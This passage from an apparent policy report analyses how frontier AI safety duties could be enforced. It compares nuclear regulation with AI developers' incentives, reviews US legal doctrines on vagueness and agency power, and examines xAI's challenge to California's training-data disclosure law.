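ONR already holds some of this information. Its Enforcement Decision Records have to justify any decision below the baseline, so an outside reviewer with access to a few hundred of them could test the last explanation directly. Comparing contractors with licensees would be most useful for AI policy, because a contractor that doesn't depend on ONR's permission is in much the same position as an AI developer that needs no licence. That comparison would need many years of records, because there are so few notices each year.

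### What delay is worth to an AI developer

California's SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, and its heaviest duties apply to frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. OpenAI's finance chief put the company's annualised revenue at more than $20 billion for 2025, a figure that has very likely grown since. Dividing by 365 gives the revenue for a day:

| Yearly revenue | Revenue per day | Time taken to earn $1 million |
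|---|---|---|
| $500 million, the SB 53 threshold | $1.4 million | About 17½ hours |
| $20 billion, OpenAI in 2025 | $55 million | About 26 minutes |

Revenue per day overstates the cost of a delay, because a company that holds back one model keeps selling its others. Suppose a new model would add 5% to annual revenue of $20 billion. A month's delay then costs $20 billion × 5% ÷ 12, or about $83 million in sales. If the company eventually recovers half of those sales, and half of the rest would have gone on running costs, it loses about $21 million. On these invented but fairly cautious assumptions, a developer could pay the maximum penalty 20 times and still gain by releasing the model on time. The total penalty could therefore matter only if a court found many violations in one release, such as one for each missed test or each day, instead of treating the release as a single violation.

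Fines cannot be the main reason why nuclear licensees comply, because they are small. The £332,500 that Sellafield Ltd paid over its cyber security was less than it spends in an hour and a half, yet the company does not ignore ONR. Small fines are therefore not enough to conclude that AI developers would ignore a regulator.

A bigger difference is who loses money while a dispute continues. When a reactor is shut and can't restart without ONR's consent, the licensee bears the cost. At an assumed price of £70 per megawatt-hour, a reactor producing 600 megawatts brings in about £1 million a day (600 × 24 × £70), and EDF had four reactors shut after the valve failed at Heysham. An AI developer that can release a model without anyone's permission keeps earning during a dispute. If the law also suspends the order during an appeal, as British law does for improvement notices, the developer can delay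 compliance for months at the cost of its legal fees, without breaking any rule or risking a fine.

The appeal rates from 1982 are a poor guide to how often AI developers would appeal, because they average over thousands of employers, many of them small and mostly facing modest repairs. A better comparison is the banks' challenge over payment protection insurance, where far more money was at stake. xAI sued over a duty merely to summarise its training data, which suggests that some developers will litigate over much less.

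AI developers would probably contest only some enforcement decisions. An order to keep better test records would cost a large company little, and fighting it would look bad. An order delaying a major release could cost tens of millions of dollars a month, and the company's lawyers would very likely at least prepare an appeal. A regulator that mostly sent letters and requested records might therefore see contest rates as low as ONR's appear to be, while one that regularly stopped releases might have to defend most of its important decisions in court. Like nuclear licensees, frontier developers are few and would deal with the same officials repeatedly. That should make them somewhat more reluctant to contest orders, but much less so than if those officials also had to approve their next model.

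### Staff and money

A regulator that expects litigation needs enough staff to do the technical work and defend it. ONR had 341 fully warranted inspectors in September 2021, up from 292 in 2016/17. In 2023, it counted 17 companies operating on the 35 sites then licensed, which gives a ratio of about 20 inspectors per company. This somewhat overstates ONR's capacity, because the same inspectors also deal with transport firms, contractors and nearly 150 organisations that hold small amounts of nuclear material.

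The bodies that oversee AI are smaller than ONR, though perhaps by less than one would expect. The UK's AI Security Institute has advertised a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. If it concentrated on six leading developers, it would have about 17 technical staff for each, not far short of ONR's ratio. But it has no power to order a developer to do anything, and OpenAI takes in more than the institute's yearly budget in revenue in under two days. The European Commission's AI Office reported more than 125 staff in 2025, but the law they work on covers far more than frontier models. California leaves the enforcement of SB 53 to its Attorney General, who must handle it alongside the state's other litigation.

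Hiring would be harder for an AI regulator than for ONR, which already complains of an ageing workforce and a competitive market for skills. A nuclear inspector's alternative is usually a job with a licensee or an engineering firm, whereas someone who can evaluate frontier models can earn several times a civil servant's pay at a developer. An AI regulator could therefore be halfway through an appeal when it loses the only person who understands the evidence.

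The source of a regulator's funding matters as well as the amount. ONR recovers most of its costs, including research, from the companies it regulates. If a licensee's problems take up more of the inspectors' time, its bill goes up. A regulator funded by a fixed government grant has to pay for a long dispute by doing less testing, and a developer with a large legal budget could take advantage of that.

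Cost recovery is only a partial answer. BEIS suggested in 2022 that ONR's fees regulations might need updating, and in 2025/26 ONR was reviewing its funding again to keep it "resilient and fit for purpose". An AI regulator would have only a handful of frontier developers to charge, so one company that disputed its invoices or left the market could leave a large gap in the regulator's budget. A statute would also have to say whether a developer's fees cover the regulator's legal costs in a case against that developer.

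### Why AI companies might comply anyway

Customers may influence a developer more than a $1 million fine would. A bank or hospital that builds a product on a model doesn't want a regulator to suddenly order changes to the model, and its contract can require the developer to comply with safety law. Government buyers can go further and exclude a supplier that has defied an order. Customer pressure is strongest on companies that sell mainly to large organisations. It is weaker on a developer with hundreds of millions of individual users, because few of them will read an enforcement notice.

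Insurers could have a similar effect. British law requires nuclear operators to hold cover for damage to others, so an insurer always has a stake in how they run their sites. Frontier developers have no such obligation. If they buy liability insurance anyway, it may exclude losses from a deliberate breach of the law, which would give them a good reason to obey an order while appealing against it. The largest developers may be able to bear the risk without insurance, so Parliament would probably have to make insurance compulsory before it could rely on insurers.

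A publicly traded company must tell investors about significant legal proceedings and regulatory risks. Executives who play down a safety order may face lawsuits from both shareholders and the regulator, and shareholders can claim far more than $1 million. But investors who care mainly about growth may want the company to fight an order that delays its best product, and the company can satisfy the disclosure rules by announcing that it has appealed.

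Reputation matters to developers that recruit people by promising to take safety seriously. Some of their staff would object, perhaps publicly, if the company released a model that a regulator had told it to hold back, but they would have less to object to if it obeyed the order and appealed. Customers and insurers would mostly react the same way, because an appeal is lawful and a company can present it as a disagreement about evidence. Concern for reputation is therefore much more likely to deter a developer from defying a regulator than from appealing.

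## Vagueness, fair notice and agency power in US courts

Most frontier AI developers are American companies, and in US courts they can challenge the law behind a safety order as well as the order itself. American courts, unlike British ones, can strike down a statute because its wording is vague. The Constitution forbids the government to take anyone's liberty or property without "due process of law", and punishing people under a law they could not understand violates that rule.

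The arguments are weaker than they sound, because American agencies have enforced open-ended duties on safety and fair dealing for decades and courts have mostly upheld them. Some of the agencies' worst defeats were over how they applied a duty rather than how Congress had worded it.

### What makes a law too vague

A law is void for vagueness if it doesn't give an ordinary person fair notice of what it forbids or requires, or if it doesn't guide officials well enough to stop them enforcing it arbitrarily.

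Courts apply these tests more or less strictly depending on the kind of law. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982). The Illinois village required a licence to sell any item "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs", with fines of up to $500 a day. The Flipside, a shop that sold records, jewellery and smoking accessories, sued before the village had enforced the ordinance. Officials gave confused testimony about which items needed a licence, and the village attorney had advised the owner to clear one section of the shop "for his protection". All eight justices who took part still upheld the ordinance.

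The Court explained that the vagueness test is looser for business rules, because companies have good reason to read the law before they act and can often ask the regulator what it means. The test is also looser for civil penalties than for criminal ones, and a law is less likely to fail it if it punishes only people who knew what they were doing. The test is stricter for a law that might discourage speech or the use of another constitutional right. The village admitted that its fines were close to criminal, so the Court applied a fairly strict test. The ordinance still passed, partly because the shop sold "roach clips", which people use to hold cannabis cigarettes.

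In Hoffman Estates v. Flipside (1982), the Supreme Court held that a company challenging a business regulation before anyone has enforced it must show that the rule is vague in every application. A company whose own conduct plainly breaks the rule can't object that the rule is unclear for others. A developer that ran no safety tests at all would therefore be poorly placed to challenge a duty to test adequately. The Court added that the village could clear up the remaining doubts about its ordinance by adopting regulations.

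The more lenient vagueness test for civil penalties is less secure for regulators than it was in 1982. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a criminal sentencing law even though some crimes clearly fell within it. Justice Gorsuch argued in a 2018 case that civil penalties can be severe enough to deserve the strict test used for criminal laws, and Rice, in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, describes the Court's 1982 categories as blunt. If Congress made fines large enough to trouble a frontier developer, its lawyers would have reason to ask for the strict test.

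Even a law that is clear enough on its face can fail when an agency changes how it interprets the law. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasters and telephone companies, enforces a ban on "indecent" broadcasts. Its 2001 guidance treated brief or isolated lapses more leniently. In 2002 and 2003 two celebrities swore during live awards shows on Fox, and ABC's police drama *NYPD Blue* showed an actress's bare buttocks for about seven seconds. In 2004 the FCC decided that a single expletive could be indecent, and it applied its new approach to all three earlier broadcasts. It fined 45 ABC stations $27,500 each, about $1.24 million in total.

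In *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside the FCC's indecency orders against two networks because neither had fair notice. The government cited a 1960 statement that televised nudity might raise a "serious question", but the Court thought one ambiguous remark could not support a fine of more than $1 million. The Court also ruled for Fox, which had not been fined, because the FCC could still use its finding to increase a later penalty and the finding could damage Fox's reputation. The Court left the indecency policy itself in place.

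The case was easier because it involved speech, but the Court said that such an abrupt change would have denied fair notice on any subject. An AI regulator will probably have to change its view of what testing is adequate often, as people find new ways to misuse models. It could apply the new view to the next release, but its legal case would be weak if it punished a developer for a model released under the old one.

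### Open duties in workplace safety

Congress wrote a broad safety duty into the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. The Act's general duty clause, quoted in ELR's *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Perez* (2014), requires employers to provide a workplace "free from recognized hazards" that cause, or are likely to cause, death or serious physical harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, relies on the clause when no specific standard covers a hazard.

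A worker's death is not enough for OSHA to prove that an employer broke the law. In *National Realty and Construction Co. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission*, as summarized by Quimbee, a foreman was riding on the running board of a loader when its engine stalled on a ramp. He jumped off, and the loader toppled onto him and killed him. The company had a policy against riding on equipment, so the question was whether it had done enough to enforce it. In 1973 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the company because OSHA had not identified what the company should have done differently, or shown that this was feasible and likely to help.

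The commission that reviews OSHA's citations had tried to fill the gap with its own ideas after the hearing, when the company could no longer respond. A later appeals opinion, *Brennan v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (on OpenJurist), cites the 1973 decision for the point that relying on new theories at that stage is unfair. The D.C. Circuit also thought that making OSHA state and defend its theory at the hearing would keep enforcement even-handed, the aim of the second vagueness test.

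OSHA met this standard in its best-known general duty case. In February 2010, a 12,000-pound killer whale called Tilikum pulled a SeaWorld trainer, Dawn Brancheau, underwater and drowned her, as Claims Journal (2014) reported. OSHA proposed a $70,000 penalty for a wilful violation, and SeaWorld contested it at a nine-day hearing, according to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission. The judge found the violation serious rather than wilful and cut the penalty to $7,000. SeaWorld still appealed, because the remedy affected its shows.

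SeaWorld argued that close contact with the whales was not a "recognized" hazard and that OSHA had no feasible way to reduce it, according to Justia's *Sea World of Florida, LLC v. Solis* (2014). The D.C. Circuit (2014) rejected both arguments 2–1. OSHA wanted trainers to stay behind barriers or keep their distance during shows, and SeaWorld already took similar precautions with Tilikum. The court also rejected SeaWorld's complaint about fair notice. Given those precautions, and because whales had continued to behave aggressively towards trainers despite SeaWorld's existing measures, the company could have foreseen that it would need to extend the stricter precautions to its other whales.

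Judge Kavanaugh, who now sits on the Supreme Court, dissented. Seyfarth's *DC Circuit Denies Review of OSHA Citation Against SeaWorld* (2014) quotes him asking "who decides that the risk to participants is too high?" He objected to OSHA regulating a danger that was part of the entertainment. A developer could similarly say that a model's dangerous knowledge of biology is part of what makes it useful to scientists. The majority answered that SeaWorld could still put on its shows. That answer would work for an order to add safeguards to a model, but less well for an order not to release it.

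A general duty clause for AI would suit some risks better than others. A developer that lists biological weapons in its own safety framework can hardly deny that it recognises the hazard. If it removed persuasion from the framework, as OpenAI did, the regulator would need evidence from the rest of the industry that persuasion is a recognised hazard. The regulator would also have to name a safeguard the developer should have used and show that it would probably have helped. Britain's "reasonably practicable" duties put that burden on the company.

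Companies have sometimes successfully challenged open-ended workplace safety rules in court. One OSHA standard required "appropriate personal protective equipment" in hazardous conditions. In 1976 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held that this was too vague to enforce when OSHA used it to demand safety lines for people working forty feet up, according to a later opinion on Justia. Other courts have upheld similar wording by asking what a reasonable person familiar with the industry would have done. That question is harder to answer for frontier AI because the leading companies still disagree about which dangers to guard against.

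### "Adequate protection" at nuclear reactors

American nuclear law uses the word "adequate" too. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must ensure that reactors provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety, but the Act does not define the phrase.

In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule on when it would order owners to upgrade existing reactors, based partly on comparing the safety gain with the cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, challenged the rule, and the D.C. Circuit struck it down in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987). The court held that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires or enforces that level. It may consider cost only when it requires more safety than that. The court reasoned that one part of the Act set a compulsory minimum and another gave the NRC discretion to go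 further, and that the rule did not clearly separate the two.

The NRC rewrote the rule, and in 1989 the same court upheld the new version. The campaigners had argued that the NRC first had to define "adequate protection" in objective terms. The court disagreed and allowed the NRC to work out the meaning through its regulations and individual decisions.

This is the closest American authority for an adequacy duty, and it helps regulators. But the challengers thought the NRC was too lenient, and no reactor owner was facing a penalty, so the court did not have to decide whether the phrase gave fair notice. The NRC also has detailed regulations and normally presumes that a reactor complying with them is adequately safe, so owners rarely have to guess what "adequate" means by itself. A new AI agency would have no such regulations in its first years, when developers would be most likely to sue.

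If Congress adopted the ruling on cost for AI, a developer could not excuse an inadequate safeguard by pointing to the revenue it would lose through delay. The agency would still have to decide how much risk was acceptable, because adequate protection does not mean zero risk.

### A vague statute and a vague order

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, has enforced one of the broadest duties in American law against technology companies. Its statute prohibits "unfair" acts or practices. Since 2005 the FTC has used this ban against companies with poor data security, and most have settled. Two companies that did not initially settle got quite different results on appeal.

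Wyndham, a hotel company, was hacked three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, the hackers obtained payment card details for more than 619,000 customers, leading to at least $10.6 million in fraud. At one hotel, the username and password for remote access were both "micros", the name of the software supplier. Wyndham argued that the FTC had never told companies which security measures the law required.

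In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and nearby states, had "little trouble" rejecting this argument. By then, a practice could be "unfair" under the statute only if it caused or was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits elsewhere did not outweigh. The court thought companies could tell from this test that they should compare the likely harm with the cost of better security. That was enough notice for a civil law on business conduct, and Wyndham had no right to a rule that would "eliminate all close calls".

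Wyndham's case was not close. The FTC alleged that the company had no firewall at critical points and no encryption for some customer files. After the second hack, Wyndham should have known that a court might find its security unreasonable. The FTC had also published a guide to good security in 2007, before the first hack, and had made very similar allegations in a 2006 complaint against another company. Neither document was binding, but both helped to show that Wyndham could have foreseen the problem. The court ruled at an early stage, when it had to assume that the FTC's allegations were true, and Wyndham later settled.

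LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, had more success by challenging the FTC's order instead of the statute. Someone had installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on its billing manager's computer, against company policy, which exposed a 1,718-page file with personal information on 9,300 people. A data-security firm downloaded the file and later passed it to the FTC. In 2016 the FTC found LabMD's security unreasonable and ordered it to maintain a programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. The order was to last at least 20 years.

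In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, cancelled an FTC order against LabMD because the order was unclear about what the company had to do. The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had broken the law. But it required clarity because breaking an FTC order could cost a company up to $41,484 per violation, or per day for a continuing one.

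To show the problem, the court imagined the FTC accusing LabMD of disobeying the order by leaving out a security measure called "x". The FTC's expert testifies that any reasonable programme needs x, and LabMD's equally qualified expert says it doesn't. The judge can't tell from the order who is right, so the FTC can't prove a violation. If the judge added x to the order anyway, the FTC could return to demand y and then z, and the court would end up managing the company's security.

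The Eleventh Circuit suggested that an order to stop employees from installing unauthorised programs might have been enforceable. The FTC could have based such an order on the LimeWire incident alone, but it used the incident to challenge LabMD's whole security programme.

A statute can be vaguer than an order because a court or agency still has to decide what the statute means for a particular company. In Wyndham's case, a court would have done this before imposing any remedy. A court enforcing an agency's final order normally asks only whether the company obeyed it. If the order just repeats the statute's general wording, nobody has decided what the company had to do. ONR's specifications avoid this problem by replacing "adequate records" with specific requirements, such as hourly temperature readings.

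*LabMD* would matter to AI developers even though it binds federal courts in only three states. A company can seek review of an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, which for a large AI developer is all of them. The FTC has written more detailed security orders since 2019, partly because of the decision. But the penalties that worried the court would be small for a frontier developer. A full year at $41,484 a day comes to $15.1 million, less than half a day's revenue for OpenAI.

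### Who decides what the words mean

For forty years, courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may find the agency's view persuasive.

*Loper Bright* may weaken adequacy duties less than other laws. The Court said that Congress can still authorise an agency to define a term, or can use words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" that give the agency some flexibility. One of its examples was a nuclear law that requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the NRC defines it. A court has to decide how much discretion Congress gave the agency and whether the agency used it sensibly. If an AI statute required "adequate" safeguards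 and told an agency to define them by regulation, a developer's objection based on *Loper Bright* would be fairly weak. If the statute only said "adequate", the developer could argue that judges should decide what the word means.

Losing deference may make the fair notice requirement easier for agencies to satisfy. The Third Circuit said that when courts defer to an agency's reading of a statute, a company is entitled to know that reading with "ascertainable certainty". Because Wyndham had insisted at least seven times that the FTC had no reading that deserved deference, the court held that the company was entitled only to notice of what the statute itself meant. Since *Loper Bright*, more cases should fall under that easier test. The stricter test probably still applies where Congress lets an agency define the duty, so the statutory wording that best protects an AI agency from *Loper Bright*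 could also require it to give clearer notice.

In June 2025, the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that a trial court in a civil enforcement case is generally free to reject an agency's interpretation, even if the defendant could have challenged it earlier and didn't. An AI developer could therefore follow most of an agency's guidance for years and still dispute the guidance's legal basis when sued.

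The major questions doctrine poses a greater risk to agencies. It requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before deciding a matter of great economic or political importance. In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked an OSHA rule that would have required about 84 million workers to be vaccinated against Covid-19 or tested weekly. OSHA had relied on a broad power to deal with grave dangers at work. In February 2026 the Court held that a 1977 emergency law did not let the president impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, and the other three thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough.

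The FTC could probably still use its ban on "unfair" practices against an AI company that leaked customer records. It would very likely fail if it used the same ban to make developers get its approval for every frontier model. A statute that named frontier models and gave an agency power over their safety would answer most of the objection that the agency lacked authority.

A developer could also argue that Congress can't delegate so much power. The test is whether Congress has given the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has not struck down a statute for lack of one since 1935. The Court declined to toughen the test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a case about charges that subsidise telephone and internet services. The challengers wanted a numerical limit on what the FCC could raise, but the Court held 6–3 that a duty to raise what was "sufficient"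 for the programme, together with the statute's other guidance, was enough. In 2023 another appeals court upheld OSHA's power to set safety standards that are "reasonably necessary or appropriate", and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. These decisions are good evidence that a federal AI agency with a clear purpose would survive such a challenge, although several justices want a stricter test.

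### Who may impose the fine

An agency with the power to define a duty may still have to go to court to fine companies that breach it. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, could not use in-house judges to impose penalties for securities fraud. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in cases like those that English common-law courts once heard. The Court found that the SEC's case was of this kind because the penalties were meant to punish and securities fraud closely resembles ordinary fraud. In dissent, Justice Sotomayor warned that the decision put more than 200 statutes in doubt.

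The FCC found that the main mobile phone companies had not protected their customers' location data. In 2024 it fined T-Mobile roughly $80 million, AT&T $57 million, Verizon $47 million and Sprint $12 million. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the companies paid and then appealed, arguing that only a jury could impose such penalties. In 2025 one appeals court cancelled AT&T's fine and two others upheld the rest.

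On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the FCC's orders don't oblige anyone to pay. If a company refuses, the Department of Justice has five years to sue and must prove its case to a jury without relying on the FCC's findings. Until the department wins, the company owes no interest and the FCC can't hold the unpaid fine against it. The SEC, by contrast, could collect its penalties directly, for example from wages.

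The companies replied that no carrier wants to defy its main regulator, so in practice they had to pay. The Court thought their choice was no worse than that of criminal defendants, who give up a jury trial if they plead guilty. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) points out that the Court declined to decide whether the FCC's orders had misled the companies into paying, which might have entitled them to a refund. Justice Thomas dissented because he would have returned the money.

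JURIST's *US Supreme Court clarifies agency powers in pair of new rulings* (2026) counted this as one of two rulings that day in favour of federal regulators. But the FCC won by showing that its fines could do little on their own. The Congressional Research Service expects that more companies may now refuse to pay and wait for a lawsuit, which it notes the Justice Department may decide not to bring because of its priorities or limited staff. The location data abuses became public in 2018 and the companies were still litigating in 2026, enough time for a frontier developer to release and retire several models.

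The wording of an AI safety duty may affect whether a regulator can fine a developer without a jury trial. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld fines imposed without a jury for breaking OSHA's workplace safety standards. *Jarkesy* left that decision in place, partly because those standards resembled a detailed building code more than an old common-law claim. In 2025 the Third Circuit followed *Atlas Roofing* when it upheld an aviation agency's fine on a company that had broken detailed packaging rules for a shipment of paint, which leaked in transit.

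A duty to take "reasonable" or "adequate" care looks much more like negligence, an old common-law claim. The Eleventh Circuit had already said that the FTC's data security standard came from negligence. So an agency that fined a developer for omitting a required test would have a decent argument that no jury was needed, but its argument would be considerably weaker if it fined the developer for inadequate safeguards in general.

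The right to a jury applies to penalties but not to orders to stop doing something, which judges have historically issued alone. An agency with clear authority would therefore not need a jury to order a developer to suspend a model, even if it needed one to collect a fine.

### Which AI duties are most exposed

State AI laws avoid several of these problems. The Seventh Amendment doesn't bind the states, *Loper Bright* interprets a federal statute, and the major questions and delegation doctrines concern power that Congress gives to agencies. However, states have their own versions of some of these rules, and the federal guarantee of due process binds them all. A developer could therefore challenge California's SB 53 for vagueness but not under *Jarkesy*, and the state's Attorney General enforces the law in court anyway.

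The ratings in this table are judgements about how likely each objection is to succeed.

| Form of AI duty | Main objection | Threat to the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Statute requiring reasonable care against serious misuse, with civil penalties set by a court | Vagueness | Low if the developer had no real safeguards; moderate if experts disagree about them |
| The same duty with prison sentences | Stricter vagueness test | Moderate; lower if it covers only knowing breaches |
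| Duty to keep a model's answers "appropriate" | Stricter vagueness test, because speech is involved | High |
| Federal statute telling an agency to define "adequate" safeguards | Delegation | Low |
| Federal agency using an old, general statute to control model releases | Major questions | High |
| Order to maintain "adequate" safeguards | Order too vague to enforce | High |
| Order to complete named tests by a set date | Agency lacked evidence or authority | Low to moderate |
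| Fine that a federal agency collects itself for inadequate care | Right to a jury | High |
| Federal approval before release, if safeguards are "adequate" | Major questions, unless Congress clearly authorises it | Low with clear authority |

Requiring approval before release is the most intrusive duty in the table, yet it may be among the easiest to defend against a fair notice challenge. If the agency refuses approval, it has not punished the developer for failing to guess a standard, and the developer can ask what is missing and apply again. The developer could still challenge the refusal as unreasonable. A duty that applies only after release interferes less with business but leads to more disputes about what the developer should have known.

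A duty about what a model says is more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge than a duty about how its developer tests or secures it. Protecting model weights from theft resembles the data security at issue in *Wyndham*, and few people would call it speech. A duty to prevent "harmful manipulation" would apply to conversations, so a developer would ask for the stricter vagueness test for laws that restrict speech. It could also argue that nobody can say where persuasion ends and manipulation begins.

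Courts have had fewer chances to test the rule against arbitrary enforcement. Wyndham gave it only a few sentences in a reply brief, and the Third Circuit did not treat it as a serious argument. A frontier developer could make the argument much more forcefully. The agency would regulate perhaps half a dozen companies, so if it acted against one, it would have to explain why it had not acted against rivals with similar safeguards, particularly if the company had recently quarrelled with the government.

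## The first lawsuits by AI developers against state AI laws

xAI has sued at least three states over their AI laws: California in December 2025, Colorado in April 2026 and Minnesota in July. Each time it sued before the law took effect, so the courts had no enforcement decision to examine and had to consider the law itself. A company that sues this early usually wants a preliminary injunction, a court order that suspends enforcement until the case is over. To get one, it normally has to show that it will probably win and that it would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. The court also weighs the harm to each side and the public interest.

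### California's duty to summarise training data

California's AB 2013, enacted in September 2024, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. The summary must cover twelve topics, including who owns the datasets, roughly how large they are, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. The law covers systems released since January 2022 and has no exemption for small companies (*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, in the newsletter Popular AI, 2026). It sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

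xAI sued on 29 December 2025, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, three days before the first deadline. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) made three claims. The company said that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, forced it to speak, and was too vague about which systems and datasets it covered and how much detail developers had to give. Vagueness came last and took up about two pages of argument, compared with about eight for trade secrets.

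Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reprints much of his reasoning. He thought the law was probably clear enough for a developer to know what to do. He conceded that the phrase "high-level summary" is "not the picture of clarity standing alone", but a precise list of topics follows it.

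xAI objected that the list was incomplete, so a developer could cover all twelve topics and still leave something out. Bernal replied that, under Ninth Circuit precedent, a standard isn't vague just because it comes without a set of factors. If a law with no list can be clear enough, a law with an incomplete one probably is too.

xAI also objected that AB 2013 doesn't define "dataset" or "data point". Bernal pointed out that the company had used "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty, and had not alleged that the industry finds the term ambiguous. A regulator could make a similar point to a developer whose published safety framework promises "appropriate" safeguards. The developer could answer, with some justification, that it can use a word in its own policy without knowing where a court would draw the line.

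Bernal left some questions open. xAI had asked whether the law covers only data used to train a system or everything used to develop it, and he said he would need evidence about what legislators intended and how the industry uses those terms. He also declined to decide whether xAI must describe systems that it licenses or adapts from other developers, because the company had not alleged that it had any.

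That last answer depended on his treating the vagueness claim as an "as-applied" challenge, in which a company must show that the law is unclear about its own conduct. xAI's motion had also attacked the law as invalid in general, or "on its face", so the company has some basis for saying that he read its claim too narrowly. He also warned that the record was thin and that later evidence might change his mind.

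Even so, the ruling is decent evidence that a loose phrase can survive an early vagueness challenge if a list follows it. It is weaker evidence that a bare duty to have "adequate safeguards" would survive, although Bernal's point about factors would help a state defend one. The two duties also differ because a developer knows, or can find out, what data it used, but may be honestly unsure whether its safeguards are adequate.

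### The trade-secret claim

xAI argued that a model is only as good as its training data, so developers compete to find sources that their rivals lack. Consumers care how well a model performs, in its view, and have little use for technical details about datasets. Publication would therefore destroy a valuable secret mainly for the benefit of competitors, and the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take property without paying for it.

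In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a trade secret can be property. Monsanto had given a federal agency data about its pesticides. The Court held that disclosing the data could be a taking if the company had submitted it while the law promised confidentiality, but not if the company knew at the time that the agency might disclose it. On that reasoning, xAI has a better claim for models it released before California passed AB 2013 than for models it trains now.

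xAI also cited *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, in which the federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law in 2002. The law would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. That is an awkward precedent for California's supporters, because Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief with a coalition of scholars and civil society groups, compared AB 2013 to an ingredient label. The comparison still has some force, since a summary of data sources reveals much less than a full recipe does.

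Bernal did not find that xAI would probably win on any of its claims. On appeal, California says that it wants only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. xAI replies that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

xAI has posted a summary that lists broad categories, such as public internet data and third-party material. If California accepts this summary, little is left of either the trade-secret claim or the duty. If it demands more detail, it will have to specify how much. Popular AI reports that when the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

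Any regulator that defends an open-ended duty in court should expect that question. A modest answer makes the duty easier for the court to uphold, but companies will quote that answer whenever the regulator later asks for more.

Trade-secret claims threaten adequacy duties less than they threaten duties to publish, because a regulator can inspect a developer's safeguards without showing them to competitors. Even if a duty did amount to a taking of trade secrets, the normal remedy would be money. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court said that courts should not generally block a government's action if the owner can obtain compensation afterwards.

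### How much California has to justify

The speech claim came closer to succeeding. The First Amendment restricts laws that compel speech as well as laws that prohibit it, and the outcome of a case often depends on which test the court applies.

| Test | What it takes to uphold the law | Who favours it for AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling state interest and a law closely fitted to it | xAI |
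| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980) | A law that directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Judge Bernal |
| The *Zauderer* test (1985) | A factual, uncontroversial disclosure that is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome | Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology |

Commercial speech, such as advertising and product information, gets less protection than other speech, so the parties disagree about whether the summaries are commercial speech. xAI cited *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 case that Elon Musk's social media company won in the Ninth Circuit. California had required large platforms to report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought those reports were probably not commercial speech, because they would reveal the company's opinions on controversial subjects.

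California's attorney general argues in his brief that AB 2013 requires disclosure only of facts that help people choose between products, which he calls "classic commercial speech" (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology relied heavily on *PhRMA v. Stolfi*, a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision about an Oregon law that makes drug companies report on their prices. The nonprofit reads the decision as treating compulsory transparency reports as commercial speech even when they don't propose a sale. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* also supports a relaxed test for accurate information about commercial products, although the institute is a free-speech organisation that might have been expected to side with xAI.

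Bernal agreed with California that the summaries are probably commercial speech, since they inform people who are deciding which model to use. He was inclined to think that AB 2013 would pass the *Zauderer* test, but he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertisements. Under *Central Hudson*, he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The company might show that high-level summaries do little to help consumers, or that California asks for more than it needs.

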